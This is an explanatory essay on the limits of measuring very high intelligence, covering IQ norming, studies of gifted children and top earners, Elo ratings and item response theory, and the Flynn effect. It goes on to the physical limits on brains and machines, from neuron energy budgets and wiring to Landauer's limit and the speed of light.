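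The conversion depends entirely on those students. If their IQs had an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, and a scientist scored *d* standard deviations above their average on the new test, the scientist's IQ is calculated as *m* + *d* × *s*. Any error in *m* therefore changes the result by the same amount. Roe's figures imply that the students averaged about 140, which is hard to believe of a whole class of doctoral students. If they averaged 130, the famous 166 falls to 156, and a smaller *s* would lower it further. Roe herself warned that the IQs rested on assumptions she had not checked for these data.

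The highest mathematical score, an IQ of 194, was far beyond the range that the method's evidence covered. A score that high corresponds to one person in 5.4 billion, and the world had about 2.6 billion people in 1952.

The scientists' scores have to be judged against how other people did under the same time limit, and Roe had at least some data on that. It is therefore a poor argument against her that most of the scientists missed a good many verbal questions, even though the example she printed, picking two opposites from "predictable, precarious, stable, laborious", is not hard. Her safest result is that eminent scientists did better than doctoral students on hard questions, but she couldn't say with any confidence how many IQ points better. The spread within the group is at least as interesting, since a man could reach the top of American science with a verbal score of 121.

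### Whether more still helps at the top

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth provides the best evidence against the popular idea that an IQ above about 120 brings no further benefit. If that idea were true of people, raising intelligence far above the human level might be pointless. The study avoided a ceiling on scores by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a test for 17-year-olds. By 17, nearly all of these children would have scored near the maximum.

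Lubinski and Kell (2018), in *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students with Intellectual Gifts*, report on 2,329 participants in the top 1% of ability. The researchers divided them into quarters by their SAT scores at 13. The lowest quarter averaged 858 points and the highest 1,231. More than 25 years later, they counted how many in each quarter had earned a doctorate, published scientific or literary work, obtained a patent, or reached the top 5% of incomes. The odds of these outcomes were 2.3 to 5 times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom. For example, if 4% of the bottom quarter had a patent, an odds ratio of 3 would mean that 11% of the top quarter had one.

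If the participants were a representative sample of the top 1%, the bottom quarter would average a deviation IQ of about 136 and the top quarter about 147, so a gap of about eleven points was enough to produce these differences.

A reviewer of one of the papers suggested that high SAT scorers had achieved more because their scores got them into better universities. The researchers responded by comparing 240 people who had attended one of the 15 leading graduate schools with 766 who had gone elsewhere. Early mathematical scores predicted patents and scientific publications within both groups. But earlier schooling may also have mattered. In a comment on the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams's post *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, a reader cites the essayist Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of one highly gifted sample from this study had some form of accelerated education. The objection is reasonable,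 because the study shows that children with higher scores achieve more in a country that looks for such children and gives them harder lessons, but it can't show how they would have done without those lessons.

The highest scorers anyone has followed in large numbers are two groups of 320 and 259 people whose mathematical or verbal scores at age 13 were in the top 1 in 10,000. Lubinski and Benbow estimated that nearly all of them had IQs above 160. In the larger group, 44% earned doctorates, against under 2% of the general population, and 15% held patents, against 1%. In the smaller group, the figures were 37% and 9%. Still, most people in both groups earned no doctorate, and the great majority held no patents.

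Their abilities were also uneven, which a single IQ for each person would not have shown. Some who were in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematics had verbal scores near the cutoff for the top 1%. Those with stronger verbal scores tended to write, while the others went into science and engineering. In another group of 563 gifted children, mathematical and verbal scores at 13 explained 10.5% of the variation in the kind of creative work they had produced by 48, and adding a test of spatial ability raised this to 18%.

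### Rich men in Sweden and Finland

A Swedish study seems to contradict the American results. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared about 59,000 men's scores on the army's compulsory entrance test with their average wages over eleven years around the age of 40. The men took the test at 18 or 19, between 1971 and 1977 or between 1980 and 1999 (Big Think). Ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at 1 SD above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay, although they earned twice as much (Linköping University, 2023). Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern.

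The American researchers selected people by ability and looked at how successful they became, while the Swedish researchers selected successful people and looked at how able they were, so both results can be true. If there are 100 brilliant men and 3,000 fairly able ones, and 30% of the brilliant men and 3% of the fairly able ones get to the top, then the top consists of 30 brilliant men and 90 fairly able ones. The brilliant men were ten times as likely to get there, but three out of four men at the top are only fairly able.

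Keuschnigg and colleagues explain the plateau by family background and by lucky breaks that lead to further breaks. They build on a model by Denrell and Liu, described in the blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. In the model, simulated people go through many trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. This helps moderately skilled people more than the most skilled, who would succeed anyway. There are so many moderately skilled people that the lucky ones fill most of the places at the very top.

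The Swedish test couldn't have detected differences among very able men in any case. *The Long-Term Cognitive and Socioeconomic Consequences of Birth Intervals*, a study of Swedish siblings that used the same army records, says the army reports scores on a nine-point scale with a mean of 5 and an SD of 2. The top category starts 1.75 SDs above the mean, at an IQ of about 126, and groups together one man in 25. This ceiling doesn't account for the plateau, since an average of 115 is well below it, but it means the scores can't be used to tell whether an IQ of 160 is better than one of 130.

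It is also unclear whether the plateau exists outside Sweden. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a very preliminary note, repeated the analysis on 336,000 Finnish conscripts with a test score and complete earnings from age 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish graphs look almost the same except in the top tenth of earners, where the Finnish line gets steeper. Of the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% scored in the highest of the nine categories. Terviö calls the difference a mystery. He suggests that the two countries may separate wages from capital income differently, or that some future high earners in Sweden didn't try very hard on the test, which Swedes took before they entered the army and Finns took after. Even in Finland, the top earners' average score was only at the 80th percentile.

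Both sides sometimes cite a large American and British analysis from 2021. Brown, Wai and Chabris checked 214 life outcomes and found no point at which more ability became harmful. When they split the top 10% into an upper and a lower half, the halves differed significantly on only 20 of the 214 outcomes, and chance alone would produce about eleven. But the two halves are only about nine IQ points apart on average, and most of the outcomes were ordinary, so one should expect a small effect. Rare achievements such as patents are better suited to the question.

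I give the most weight to the American study of precocious children, because it was the only one with a test hard enough to distinguish among the highest scorers. It gives good reason to think that greater ability keeps helping up to about the top 1 in 10,000. Beyond that, there are too few people to study.

 

### Rank and quantity

An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. On the Mohs scale of hardness, which is ordinal, a mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number. Topaz has an 8, corundum a 9 and diamond a 10, but by direct measurement corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured.

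IQ points mark positions in a population, so their even spacing doesn't make IQ an interval scale of intelligence. Going from 100 to 115 takes a person past 34% of humanity, and going from 145 to 160 takes them past about 0.13%. The norming procedure doesn't establish whether the second step adds as much intelligence as the first. Stretching or compressing the top of the scale would leave everyone in the same order.

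Using an ordinal scale does little harm within the usual range, since schools and employers want to know how people rank. Above the highest-ranking person, the scale can only show that someone ranks higher, not by how much.

### What a 300-IQ human would be

People interested in human enhancement have argued online about whether an IQ of 300 is a coherent idea. One participant took the definition literally, so that a person with an IQ of 300 is cleverer than all but one in 10⁴⁰ naturally born people. Since skull size, energy and the speed of nerve signals all limit brains, the participant argued, that person would be at the limit of the human range, as would a person with an IQ of 250 or 1,000. By the same argument, an engineered mind cleverer than every human would have an infinite IQ, and measuring it would require a new scale.

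Another participant answered with the example of maize. A breeder can produce a plant with more protein than any earlier plant, and it makes sense to say that it is ten SDs above the old average. The reply was that protein can be measured in grams, independently of how the plants rank, while IQ testers have no comparable quantity.

This reply is correct about IQ as a whole, but parts of an IQ test do have natural units. Reaction time comes in milliseconds, vocabulary in words, and memory span in the number of digits a person can repeat. If one of these correlates with *g* at *r*, a person *y* SDs up on *g* should be about *r* × *y* SDs up on it. Suppose people can repeat 7 digits on average, with an SD of 1.3, and that the correlation is 0.5. An IQ of 300 is 13.33 SDs above the mean, so the prediction is

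7 + 0.5 × 13.33 × 1.3 = 15.7 digits

Unlike the "one in 10⁴⁰" reading, that is a definite claim about the world, but a student could satisfy it by practising. In an experiment around 1980, an undergraduate with ordinary abilities trained himself over many months to repeat about 80 digits, and nobody took this as evidence of superintelligence. The correlation between *g* and the number of digits a person can repeat holds among people who haven't practised, and it might not hold in a mind built differently.

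Someone else suggested going back to mental age. On that measure, a six-year-old with an IQ of 300 would do as well as the average 18-year-old. This is clear enough for a child, but an 18-year-old with the same IQ would need a mental age of 54, which has no clear meaning because average test performance does not keep rising through adulthood.

A critic quoted in *All of GeneSmith's Comments + Replies*, a collection of exchanges with a writer on gene editing, objects to quoting figures like 7 or 20 standard deviations, because real data seldom support even 4. Beyond that, one can only report that a result is outside the validated range. The objection applies to predictions of IQs above 1,000 from gene editing, but it concerns only the number and leaves open how capable such a person would be.

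### Elo ratings

Chess players have a scale that already extends past humans. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives every player a rating, and the difference *X* between two ratings predicts the score of the higher-rated player, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*X*/400))

A difference in Elo rating has a meaning that a difference in IQ lacks, because it predicts how two players will score against each other. A player with a lead of 100 points is expected to score 64%, one with a lead of 200 points 76%, and one with a lead of 400 points 91%. The scale needs no norming sample and has no upper limit. If a program scores 76% against the world champion, its rating is 200 points higher than the champion's, and a second program that scores 76% against the first is rated another 200 points higher.

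The meaning of a chess rating depends on a strong assumption about how results combine. If A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C, the formula implies that A will score 76% against C. This may not hold for players with contrasting styles. The international chess federation has long treated most differences above 400 points as exactly 400, effectively admitting that the formula is unreliable when players are far apart in strength. Errors also accumulate over a chain of comparisons. If each of nine links is uncertain by 10 points, the whole chain is uncertain by about 30 if the errors are independent, and by up to 90 if they are all in the same direction.

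Chess can limit how far apart two ratings get. A strong enough program with the white pieces can always force a draw from the usual starting position, so if the players alternate colours, it scores at least 25% against a perfect player even if it loses every game with black. Under the formula, a 25% score corresponds to a gap of 191 points, so the perfect player could never be rated further ahead than that, however much deeper its understanding. Organisers get round this by starting games from positions in which one side is nearly lost, but then the ratings depend on which positions they choose.

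For general intelligence, somebody has to choose which contests count from a much wider range. A mind could be 2,000 points ahead at chess but worse at negotiating.

### Item response theory

Psychologists have their own version of Elo, in which people play against questions. Item response theory gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, both on one scale. In the simplest model, which has one parameter for each question, the chance of a correct answer is

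*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*b* − θ))

A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a question gets it right half the time. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and three more raise it to 95%. Apart from the size of the units, this is the Elo formula. Some Nordic military tests already use the theory. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* lists it as the basis of the Danish test, although Danish conscripts are still scored on a nine-point scale.

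The advantage is that ability no longer depends on who else took the test. Two people can answer different questions and still get comparable results, so a tester can give hard questions to able people and skip the easy ones. The formula also gives a meaning to an IQ of 300. If ability in the population has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 in the formula's units, an IQ of 300 is an ability of 13.33. Such a person would have an even chance of solving a problem that the average person would solve about once in 600,000 attempts, and a person with an IQ of 175 about once in 4,200.

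This is far more informative than one in 10⁴⁰, but it depends on the set of questions. On another set, the SD of ability might be 2 units, and the average person's chance would fall from one in 600,000 to one in 380 billion. The formula also has to hold in a region where nobody can check it. We can estimate a question's difficulty only if somebody sometimes answers it correctly. If no human ever does, the data are compatible with any difficulty above a certain level. The estimated ability of a person who answers every question correctly is infinite.

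A deeper problem is that the equal units are partly a choice. Define a new ability *A* = *e*^θ and a new difficulty *B* = *e*^*b*. The formula becomes

*P* = *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

and makes exactly the same predictions for every person and every question. But abilities of 0, 1 and 2, which were evenly spaced, are now 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Nothing in the answers can tell a psychologist which spacing is the true one. Anyone who says that each step in IQ brings accelerating returns, or diminishing ones, has to say on which scale.

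### Problems with a built-in difficulty

Testers can also base a problem's difficulty on how it is made rather than on how people perform. In Raven's matrices, a common type of IQ question, the test-taker works out which pattern completes a grid. A computer can generate such grids by combining rules, such as "rotate each shape" and "add one dot per row", and can add more rules without limit. It can also write short random programs whose next output the test-taker must predict. Both methods provide an endless supply of problems, and no person has to solve a problem before it goes into the test. Testers can also make existing problems harder by allowing less time or removing information.

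Such tests would usefully remove the ceiling, but the tester would still have to decide whether going from four rules to five is as large a step as going from five to six. Difficulty also depends on the solver. Twelve rules at once overwhelm a person's working memory, but a simple program can check every combination. The random programs depend on the language they are written in, since a pattern that takes one line in one language may take twenty in another. The tester makes these choices, and different choices could give the same performance a score of 250 or 600.

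### The same test, two generations apart

IQ norms become unreliable over time, as well as at the top of the scale. In the twentieth century, raw scores on IQ tests rose in nearly every country that kept records. This trend is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek pooled results from almost four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013 and found an average gain of about 2.8 IQ points a decade.

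Test publishers periodically renorm their tests, which resets the average to 100 and hides the rise in scores. Terviö's Finnish army records show an example. Men born in 1962 averaged 5.05 on the army's nine-point scale. The cutoffs between points then stayed fixed while scores rose, until the average reached 5.87. In 1996 the army apparently redrew the cutoffs, and the average dropped to 5.17 within a year, even though raw scores on all three subtests were still rising. Each point on the scale is half an SD, so the rise was about 6 IQ points over some thirteen birth years, and the drop was about 5.

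The same raw score probably reflected something different in 1920 than in 2020. With gains of 2.8 points a decade, the average person of a century ago would have an IQ of about 72 by today's norms, close to the level at which psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. But people then ran farms and railways, and they were evidently not disabled.

Psychologists can test this with what they call measurement invariance. In a factor model, a person's expected score on a subtest is

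τ + λη

where η is the person's level on the underlying factor, λ is how strongly the subtest depends on it, and τ is the score that goes with an η of zero. If a test measures the same thing in two generations, τ and λ are the same in both, and only η can differ. The gain on each subtest must then be λ times the gain in η. Suppose two subtests have λs of 0.8 and 0.4. If the first rises by 0.4 SD, the second has to rise by 0.2. If it rises by 0.6 instead, something other than the factor has changed, such as how familiar people are with that kind of puzzle.

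In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues ran this test on five sets of data from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, in which two generations had taken the same tests up to sixty years apart. Invariance failed in all five. At most part of the rise in scores came from gains in the factors the tests are supposed to measure. This is a problem for putting very different minds on the IQ scale, because the comparison already fails between Estonian schoolchildren of the 1930s and the 1990s, who had the same kind of brain.

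In several rich countries, scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that the scores of Norwegian conscripts rose from the birth cohort of 1962 to that of 1975, then fell until 1991, the last cohort they studied. They also compared brothers. Later-born brothers scored higher on average than earlier-born ones during the rise and lower during the decline, and these differences within families were large enough to account for both trends. Some people had blamed such declines on immigration or on less intelligent parents having more children, but a change in the mix of families can't explain differences between brothers, who have the same parents. The cause must therefore be environmental, and might include schooling, reading habits or the way young men approach the test.

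More recent American scores have moved in both directions. Elizabeth Dworak, William Revelle and David Condon reported in 2023 on 394,378 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning, matrices, and series of letters and numbers, but rose for mentally rotating objects. The participants were volunteers, so the changes may reflect a shift in the kind of person who takes online tests. If the changes are real, whether Americans became more or less intelligent in those years depends on how much weight one gives each type of puzzle.

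## 1960 to 2026: what limits a brain, and what limits any thinking machine

The physical limits of a brain are measured in watts, centimeters and meters per second. These units mean the same thing for a person, a whale or a computer, whereas an IQ score is defined relative to a sample of people.

### Feeding it

An adult human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. That is about a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest, and most of it goes to signaling. In the human cortex, the folded outer layer that handles perception, language and planning, communication between cells uses 80% of the energy, the journalist Douglas Fox reported in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011).

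In children the brain's share of the body's energy is far larger, and researchers used to think that it peaked at birth. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used brain scans to work out how much glucose the brain burns at each age, and found that the peak comes later, at the age of four or five according to PsyPost. The brain then uses energy at a rate equal to 66% of the body's resting metabolism, or 43% of the child's daily energy needs. Children's bodies grow most slowly when their brains need the most energy. Slow growth is an evolutionary disadvantage, because a child who takes longer to grow up is more likely to die before having offspring.

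A brain's energy use depends more on its number of neurons than on its size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* that a neuron uses about the same amount of energy regardless of species. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and uses 400 kilocalories a day, or just under 5 per billion neurons, so a brain with twice as many neurons would need another 400. A person today can get that from a large sandwich, but a wild ape would have to forage for it. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* (2015), the other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use about 9% of their calories, and they already forage for up to eight hours a day.

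Herculano-Houzel thinks that human ancestors got past this barrier by cooking, which makes plants easier to digest and fat easier to extract. By her account, they began using fire around 1.5 million years ago, and their brains grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 60 billion and then 86 billion. The timing fits, but the neuron counts of extinct species are estimates based on skulls, and traces of fire that old are rare and disputed.

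Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler had proposed another source of energy in 1995. Their expensive-tissue hypothesis holds that a better diet let human ancestors manage with a smaller gut, which freed energy for the brain. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that cichlid fish with bigger brains have smaller guts. The guppies in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) are better evidence, because researchers had bred them for brain size and the large-brained lines had ended up with smaller guts. The results for mammals are mixed. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* mentions a trade-off between brains and testes in bats that does not hold for mammals in general, and a study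 of small mammals that found no link between brain size and gut length.

*Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* (Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues, 2024) was the first test of the hypothesis in people. The researchers scanned 70 young women, measuring muscle and four other organs instead of the gut, which moves too much to show up clearly in a scanner. They estimated the effect of investment in the brain on these tissues at −0.41, which agrees with the hypothesis, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.13 to 0.23, which includes no effect. The hypothesis may well be wrong about the gut, but the energy for the brain still has to come from somewhere, whether muscle, fat, growth or offspring.

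### Giving birth to it

A large head also has to fit through the mother's pelvis. In 1960 the American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn called this the obstetrical dilemma. Upright walking favored a compact pelvis, but bigger-brained babies needed a wider birth canal. Washburn suggested that humans evolved to give birth earlier as a compromise. Human newborns have less than 30% of their adult brain size, compared with about 40% for chimpanzees, and are correspondingly helpless.

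Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, disputed both halves of this explanation. Human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of our size. The pelvis would need to be only 3 centimeters wider for human babies to be born with the same share of their adult brain size as chimpanzees. Their brains would measure 640 cubic centimeters instead of 350 to 400, but the width of a sphere grows much more slowly than its volume. Some women already have a pelvis that wide. In a study of 15 men and women, wider hips did not make the muscles that steady the body during walking work harder.

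Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that the mother's metabolism sets the limit, and that labor begins when the fetus needs more energy than she can supply. A pregnant woman seemed to approach a ceiling of about 2.1 times her normal resting energy use.

That ceiling came from measurements of 12 British women. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, pooled 12 studies of 303 women in eight countries and found little evidence for it. Women in a third of the studies exceeded it, and average energy use kept rising until birth instead of levelling off. The researchers calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms at 40 weeks to reach the supposed limit, and few weigh that much. A 2026 review, *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy*, still gives the metabolic explanation a role alongside the pelvis.

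Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, defend a broader version of Washburn's idea. Their reanalysis of earlier data suggests that wider hips do make walking take slightly more energy. A roomier birth canal also raises the risk that the pelvic floor will fail to hold up the organs above it. That risk rises gradually with the size of the canal, whereas a canal that is slightly too small for the baby could kill both mother and child. The best average size for a population is therefore small enough that some women's canals are too small for their babies, which would explain why dangerous births have persisted for so long.

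The pelvis therefore probably limits the size of the newborn's head, and it is a more convincing explanation than the mother's metabolism. But it only weakly limits the adult brain, because more than 70% of the brain's growth happens after birth. Even doubling the volume of a newborn's brain would make it only 26% wider, since 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2.

### What is in a big brain

Even if food and childbirth were no obstacle, a bigger brain would not necessarily be better. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but cows are not noticeably cleverer than mice.

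Herculano-Houzel's method of counting neurons helps to explain this. Researchers grind brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that come from neurons, and count them in small samples. Applied to large animals, the method gives these figures:

| | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
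| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | about 4.5 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5% of the elephant's neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. Humans have more neurons in the cortex than elephants do.

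Not everybody accepted that lead, because an older method of counting under the microscope had given the minke whale about 13 billion cortical neurons and the pilot whale over 37 billion. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, cut the cortex of one half of a whale's brain into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in every block, and doubled the total to get 3.2 billion. They attribute the older figures to too few samples. They studied only one minke whale and no pilot whales, but differences between individuals are too small to explain a fourfold disagreement.

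Primates owe their advantage to small neurons. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as the brain does, so their number grows more slowly than the brain. A rodent brain with twice the mass of another has only 60% more neurons, but an owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice the neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing tens of kilograms. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Fox that the number of cortical neurons and the speed of their signals are the only traits that correlate closely with intelligence across species.

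The well-known neuron counts for humans are uncertain. The average of 86 billion comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that with so few brains the true male average could lie between 73 and 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had more neurons (72 billion) than the heaviest, at 1,403 grams (63 billion). Counts for the cortex alone also vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies in which the person with the most cortical neurons had at least about twice as many as the person with the fewest.

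### Brain size and IQ

People with bigger brains score higher on IQ tests on average, but the effect has shrunk as the samples have grown. The first study to measure the brains of healthy men by magnetic resonance imaging reported a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and IQ. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24. They also repeated the calculation with many defensible choices of data and method. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were 0.26 or less. Studies with weak results seem to have gone unpublished more often, so the true correlation may be lower still. *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs* describes a study of 13,608 adults that found a correlation of 0.19.

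The square of 0.24 is 0.058, so brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. It is nearly useless for judging an individual. Someone who guesses 100 for everybody's IQ will typically be wrong by 15 points, and someone who also knows each person's brain volume will be wrong by

15 × √(1 − 0.058) = 14.6 points

The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates argue that the correlation between brain volume and intelligence is about 0.40 when intelligence is measured with good tests. Even that correlation would leave 84% of the variation in intelligence unexplained by brain volume.

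The same correlation of 0.24 implies that size alone could achieve little. Each standard deviation of brain volume, roughly a tenth of the average volume, goes with 3.6 IQ points. A person would need a brain about 40% bigger to gain 15 points from size alone, assuming that size is the cause and that the relationship holds for brains that large. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, well-fed children may grow larger brains and do better on tests without one causing the other.

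Fox's article offered the brain's wiring as a better explanation. In 2009 one team found higher IQs in people whose brain regions communicate through fewer intermediate stops. Another team, studying 29 volunteers, found better working memory in those with the most direct and fastest connections. The idea is plausible, but it has not held up well for the brain as a whole. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* compared general intelligence with the overall efficiency of the brain's network in several separate samples. The correlations ran from −0.05 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant. *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026) reports the same result from a newer study, although the connections of particular regions did matter there. So neither the size of a brain nor its overall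 efficiency comes close to explaining why some people score 140.

### Longer wires

Wiring limits how far a brain can grow. A neuron sends its signals along an axon, a thin fiber that can run from one side of the brain to the other. In a bigger brain, signals have further to go and arrive later unless the axons are thicker, because thicker axons carry signals faster. According to the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40%. But many long axons are insulated with a fatty substance called myelin, and their signal speed rises roughly in proportion to their width.

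Suppose that a brain grew to eight times its volume, with eight times as many neurons of the same size. It would be twice as wide. Eight times as many axons would cross it, each twice as long, and to deliver their signals on time they would have to be twice as fast. Insulated axons would then need twice the width, and so four times the cross-section. The wiring would take up

8 × 2 × 4 = 64 times as much space

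in a brain only eight times as large. It would also push everything else further apart, so the axons would have to be longer again. The neuroscientist Jan Karbowski makes the same point about the corpus callosum, the cable between the two halves of the brain. If it grew fast enough to keep the halves equally well connected, it would force them so far apart that the brain would gain nothing.

Large brains cope with their size by giving up some connections. They are divided into more specialized areas, with dense wiring inside each area and few long axons between them. Neuroscientists used to see this specialization as a mark of intelligence. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, thinks it is mostly a way of coping with poor connections, which may be true at least of cows.

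### Thinner wires

Heat limits the obvious remedy, which is to make everything smaller. An axon carries its signal by opening ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. These valves are so small that heat, the random jostling of molecules, can flip them. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, compares a channel to a switch on a spring. If the spring is loose, noise keeps flipping the switch, and a stiffer spring makes it reliable but takes more energy each time the cell uses it.

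A neuron's ion channels open easily at random, so it relies on having many of them. If 10,000 channels are open on average, the count at any moment varies randomly by about 100, or 1%. If only 100 are open on average, it varies by about 10, or 10%. A thin axon has room for few channels, and below a certain width a single channel that opens by chance can set off a false signal.

*Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) puts the lower limit on axon width at 80 to 100 nanometers. Laughlin gave Fox a higher figure, saying that axons become impossibly noisy at 150 to 200 nanometers. In the paper's simulations, a 200-nanometer axon fired by accident about once a second, which is a nuisance but would still let it carry signals. The side branches that carry signals locally in the cortex average 300 nanometers, so in principle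 they could be about a third as wide.

Shrinking axons would make their signals less precise well before the limit, though. Faisal and Laughlin sent the same pattern of signals down the simulated 200-nanometer axon 60 times and compared the arrival times. The timing error grew from 0.38 milliseconds at the start to about 0.6 after 2 millimeters. Over the same distance, the information in each signal fell by roughly a quarter, from about 3.5 bits to 2.6. Thinner axons also carry signals more slowly. A brain with finer wiring could fit in more neurons, but each would receive less information from the others, and it would arrive later.

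Laughlin doubts that brains face any hard limit like the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, in which each addition takes more resources and helps less. That also seems to be the best reading of the evidence on wiring. It implies that a much larger human brain would gain too little to justify the extra resources, but not that the present one is the best that neurons can do.

### The least energy a bit can cost

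Machines don't have to use ion channels, but they can't escape heat either. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy that it takes to erase one bit of information. Before the erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. The laws of physics don't let two different pasts merge into one without a trace, so the lost difference has to pass into the surroundings as heat. The minimum is

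*kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, 310 degrees above absolute zero, it comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 = 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Antoine Bérut and colleagues confirmed the principle in 2012 by moving a microscopic glass bead between two positions in a laser trap. The more slowly they erased the bit represented by the bead's position, the closer the heat released came to Landauer's minimum.

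A machine with the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase up to

20 ÷ (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

The nearest thing to a basic operation in the brain is a synaptic event, in which one neuron passes a signal to another across a contact point called a synapse. A human brain probably has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. If the average synapse passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ of these events a second. Landauer's limit is 7 million to 700 million times that rate.

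Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use, so a computer that imitates even one synaptic event crudely has to do at least a multiplication, which can take a thousand operations on single bits. A synaptic event is therefore not equivalent to erasing one bit, and it doesn't follow that a machine could think millions of times more efficiently than a person. If an event is worth 1,000 erasures, the gap falls to a factor of between 7,000 and 700,000.

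Reaching Landauer's minimum also requires a machine to work very slowly and tolerate errors. The chance that heat will flip a switch is roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy needed to push the switch over. For an error rate of one in 10¹⁵, *E* has to be about 35*kT*, or 50 times the minimum. Laughlin's spring is an example of the same constraint, which applies to any switch. If the machine loses that energy at every step, the gap shrinks to a factor of between 140 and 14,000. Moving bits from place to place takes additional energy, as it does in the cortex.

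The figure in the millions is therefore only an upper bound on what better hardware could gain from the same power, and the real margin could be thousands of times smaller. A computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum, but ordinary computers erase bits all the time. However, a machine isn't limited to 20 watts. One that draws a megawatt uses as much power as 50,000 brains, and its size isn't limited by the need to fit through a birth canal.

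### How fast a thought can travel

The fastest axons in the human body carry signals at about 120 meters a second. Light is 2.5 million times faster. A signal at 120 meters a second takes 1.25 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimeters wide, and most axons in the cortex are much slower than that. In that time, light travels 375 kilometers in a vacuum, or about 250 kilometers through glass fiber. A computer the size of a small country could therefore send a signal from one end to the other as quickly as the fastest axons could send one across a brain.

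The speed of light does eventually set a limit. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel along the ground to the other side of the Earth, so a computer that covered the planet would have the elephant's problem. Each part could work very fast, but decisions that involved the whole computer would be slow.

### Which limits apply to what

Scarce calories limit the brains of animals that have to forage, and the pelvis limits the brains of animals that give birth. Neither limits intelligence itself, and plentiful food and Caesarean sections have already loosened both constraints for many people.

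Slow axons, bulky wiring and noisy channels would limit any brain made of neurons, even one with plenty of energy. Roth adds that the brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look nothing alike but use the same basic circuits for vision, navigation and memory. Fox takes this as a sign that evolution may already have found the best design. The fact that such different animals arrived at the same circuits is good evidence about what works with neurons, but it can't show what would work with other components, since all these animals' brains are built from neurons. The biologist Heinrich Reichert compares evolution to building a battleship out of modified airplane parts.

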